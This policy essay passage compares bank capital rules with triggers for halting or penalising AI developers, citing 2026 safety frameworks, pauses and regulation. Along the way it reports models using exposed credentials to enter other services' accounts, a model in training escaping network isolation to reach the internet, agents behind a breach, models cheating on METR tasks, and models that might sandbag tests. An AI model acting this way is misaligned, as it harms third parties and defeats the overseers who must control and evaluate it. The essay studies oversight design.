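People also tend to search harder after a failure. While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other services, some of them during other tests. Without the breach, those cases might never have been found. Refutations would therefore tend to cluster even if the underlying mistakes were unrelated.

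A fixed testing budget for every claim would reduce both problems. The independent body could also count a claim as refuted if the developer did not let anyone test it, just as the Basel rules count a day with missing figures as an exception. The body would still have to decide how large the budget should be, and a small one would make every developer look accurate.

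## What could trigger consequences for an AI developer

Counting an AI developer's refuted claims changes nothing unless the count leads to a consequence. Under the Basel Committee's rule, a bank knows in advance that ten exceptions will raise its multiplier from 3 to 4. No such rule applies to AI developers, and people who want one disagree about what should trigger a penalty or a halt. Some would use a measured number, such as a test score or the computing power used in training. Others would act when a developer fails to show that its system is safe, or would leave the decision to a named body.

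### A measured number

In AI policy, an if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a stated ability, the developer will put stated safeguards in place and hold the model back until they are ready. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has this form. A model that reaches the framework's High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

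OpenAI defines both levels in words, so someone has to judge whether the test results meet them. A threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires less judgment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but it may try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. This resembles the yellow zone, where a count creates a presumption and the bank can argue against it.

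A trigger based on training compute can apply earlier than any test, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. But better tools and prompting can make a model more capable without increasing that compute.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed another number. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

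Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures are hard to compare partly because laboratories split text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict text equally well, but one uses pieces averaging four characters and the other uses pieces averaging five, a perplexity of 4 for the first is equivalent to about 5.7 for the second. OpenAI also calculates its published figures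 with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Developers can tailor their results to any numerical trigger. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) notes that before the 2008 crisis, the capital reported by banks that later failed showed no sign of trouble. The result can also depend on a small scoring decision. A trigger set at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard treatment of cheating, but would have applied under both alternatives.

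### A failure to show safety

A developer can also face consequences for missing evidence. In the yellow zone, the Basel Committee told supervisors to presume that an add-on applied unless the bank proved its model sound, and a developer could bear the same burden of proof. It would usually meet that burden with a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a set of "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

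OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company treats full safety cases as a goal, because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the working version the company had by November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviews are internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

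The main objection is that the developer writes the argument and someone has to judge it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents suggests that a company can satisfy the law without showing regulators how it really makes decisions, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since a law and a company policy may ask for different things.

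Setting the standard of proof is even harder. A developer cannot prove that nobody could misuse its model, so a reviewer who demanded such proof would reject every system. Reviewers have to judge how much evidence short of proof is enough. Every developer would also have to write a safety case for every model, whereas a bank with an accurate model reaches the yellow zone in about one year in ten and otherwise has nothing to explain. Reviewers who see many similar safety cases may stop reading them closely.

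### A decision by a named body

The body could be a government agency. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one that could block or withdraw dangerous models after outside tests. He compared it to the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

He went further in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his five principles for a federal law:

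- Developers would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release.
- Agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the regulator could ban a release.
- Independent assessors would work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors.
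- The law would block the training or release of models that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and an agency would set the thresholds.

The last principle combines all three triggers. The number starts the process, missing safeguards justify the block, and the agency decides. That seems better than relying on any one trigger.

The US government has already acted against AI developers without a rule for when to do so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, and calls on Congress to create an expert agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead suggested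 an industry body like FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and ask developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Illinois, SB 315 deals with outside audits of frontier developers. An audit finding has consequences only if somebody is required to act on it.

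Critics of letting an agency decide worry about who will influence it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. But leaving the decision to developers makes this problem worse. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. Others think any threshold is too permissive. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

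### What the companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing or delaying training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy required at each capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment and introduced published safety goals and regular risk reports.

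Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for the change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He accepts that Anthropic had let people think it was bound. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

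Measurement was also difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it liked. If Anthropic had kept the pause, the decision to use it would have depended on those assessments, made by the company that stood to lose from pausing.

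Anthropic delayed pre-training for its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had caused the delay.

OpenAI kept its framework and paused twice. In August it stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, whereas a bank cannot change the traffic-light zones in a year when it has too many exceptions.

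The September halt had a different cause. On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

A delay is the closest equivalent to an add-on for AI developers, because it costs money and can vary in length. The table compares the delays with growth in the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete, using AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months.

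| Delay | Length | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | 5% |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 7% |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least 42 days | At least 23% |
| Amodei's proposed wait before using a model on its successors | 60 to 90 days | 34% to 55% |

These delays stopped different kinds of work, so the table compares only their lengths. Anthropic plans to start with a 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research, much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. In each case the company chose the length. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An open-ended pause is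 a sensible way to run a safety programme, but a rival or a regulator cannot tell in advance what it will require.

### Writers who use the Basel comparison and one who rejects it

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows openly from Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Basel III requires extra capital buffers, some of which rise in boom years, and more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The paper proposes a two-layer warning system for frontier AI with numerical buffers. Its author argues that companies use their frameworks to assess one model at a time, while risk can build up across several models and laboratories at once. The July breach gives this argument some support, since many agents acted together.

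*Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) rejects Basel's arithmetic as a model for AI. It lists losses that the rules handled badly, including about $6 billion at Société Générale and $1.4 billion at Daiwa from fraudulent trading. This objection doesn't apply to the backtest, because VaR models aren't meant to forecast fraud. The paper's better objection is that economies need banks, so a flawed rule is unlikely to close all of them, but it could easily close a young AI company. The largest add-on raises a bank's capital requirement by a third, whereas a blocked release could leave a start-up with nothing to sell. This is a reason to grade the consequences for AI developers, as the Basel Committee did for banks.

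*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank supervision assumes a validated model will stay much the same until the next review. But an AI developer may release several models between annual reviews, so there would have to be one record for the company, with the claims about each new model added to it.

### Who would count the exceptions

A bank counts its own exceptions, but its supervisor receives the same daily figures and can check the count. Evidence about AI systems is spread over several levels.

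| Level | What it can observe | What it cannot observe | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training runs, internal use and its own tests | Rivals' unreleased models | Whether to stop a run today |
| National institute | Several developers' models, and secret information about threats | Whatever developers withhold, unless the law gives it access | Whether a claim has failed or a model has crossed a threshold |
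| International body | The institutes' methods and findings | The models themselves | Common definitions, and disagreements between institutes |

The national institute is best placed to keep the count, because a developer would be judging its own errors and an international body would have too little access to the evidence. The institute would also need reports from outside the companies, because Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

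Assessors embedded at AI companies could supply much of the information that a national institute cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but thezvi reports that they would get less access than an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Bank supervisors also read confidential files, under laws that punish leaks, so a law could probably address this concern better than a private contract.

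A developer that disputed a finding could ask the institute to have a second team repeat the test, and then appeal to a court. In the EU, the Court of Justice can already cancel or change a fine imposed by the Commission. If two national institutes disagreed about a model, the international body could ask a third to run the test, but each government would still decide what happened in its country. The Basel Committee has the same limit, which is why EU and US banks got different relief in 2020.

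The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no legal power to demand access. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for internal and external auditors but is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

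### Which of the banks' substitutes would work

When losses are too rare to test a model, bank supervisors compare several banks' estimates for the same portfolio, add safety margins and set strict defaults. These substitutes work differently for AI developers.

Comparing evaluators should work better than comparing banks. A supervisor cannot tell which of two banks is wrong when they give different default probabilities for the same borrower. But a team that gets a model to build a working cyberattack has shown that the model can do it, even if another team fails, so the regulator should use the highest verified result rather than the average.

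Extra evaluators help more when they search in different ways. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of four evaluators has a 50% chance of finding it. If they search independently, all four miss it about 6% of the time. But suppose that in 30% of cases the ability appears only with a method that none of them knows. Even if each evaluator still succeeds half the time overall, all four miss it in about 30% of cases. All four could also miss it if the model recognised tests and underperformed.

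Margins are harder to transfer from banking to AI because they have to be measured in some unit. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones.

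Time horizons are measured in units of time, so a regulator could treat GPT-5.6 Sol as having a horizon of 40 hours, the top of METR's standard interval, just as a bank can use an upper bound on a default probability. But if METR leaves out the attempts in which the model cheated, the top of the interval is 11,400 hours, which would put the model over almost any threshold. Margins also shrink as models improve. At AISI's February rate, a sixfold margin in the length of hacking tasks would last about a year.

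A strict default treats missing evidence as bad news, as the Basel rules do when a bank has no figure for a day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied one to Astra in August by pausing any work on the model that did not meet its tighter security requirements. The default delayed OpenAI somewhat and turned out to be right.

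Whether a default is worthwhile depends on its price. If *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent and *C* its cost, the precaution pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the chance of a loss is 5%, a precaution is justified only when the loss it would prevent is more than 20 times its cost. Filters that block dangerous biology questions easily meet this condition. A long halt to all training costs far more, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to conclude that the evidence is good enough to keep training.

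A default can also become less useful as models improve, because developers will be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in more of them. If the default applies to every new model, it no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. A regulator could address this by applying the safeguards at once and giving the developer a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to produce evidence or face the next consequence on the scale. OpenAI needed 25 days to settle the question about Astra.
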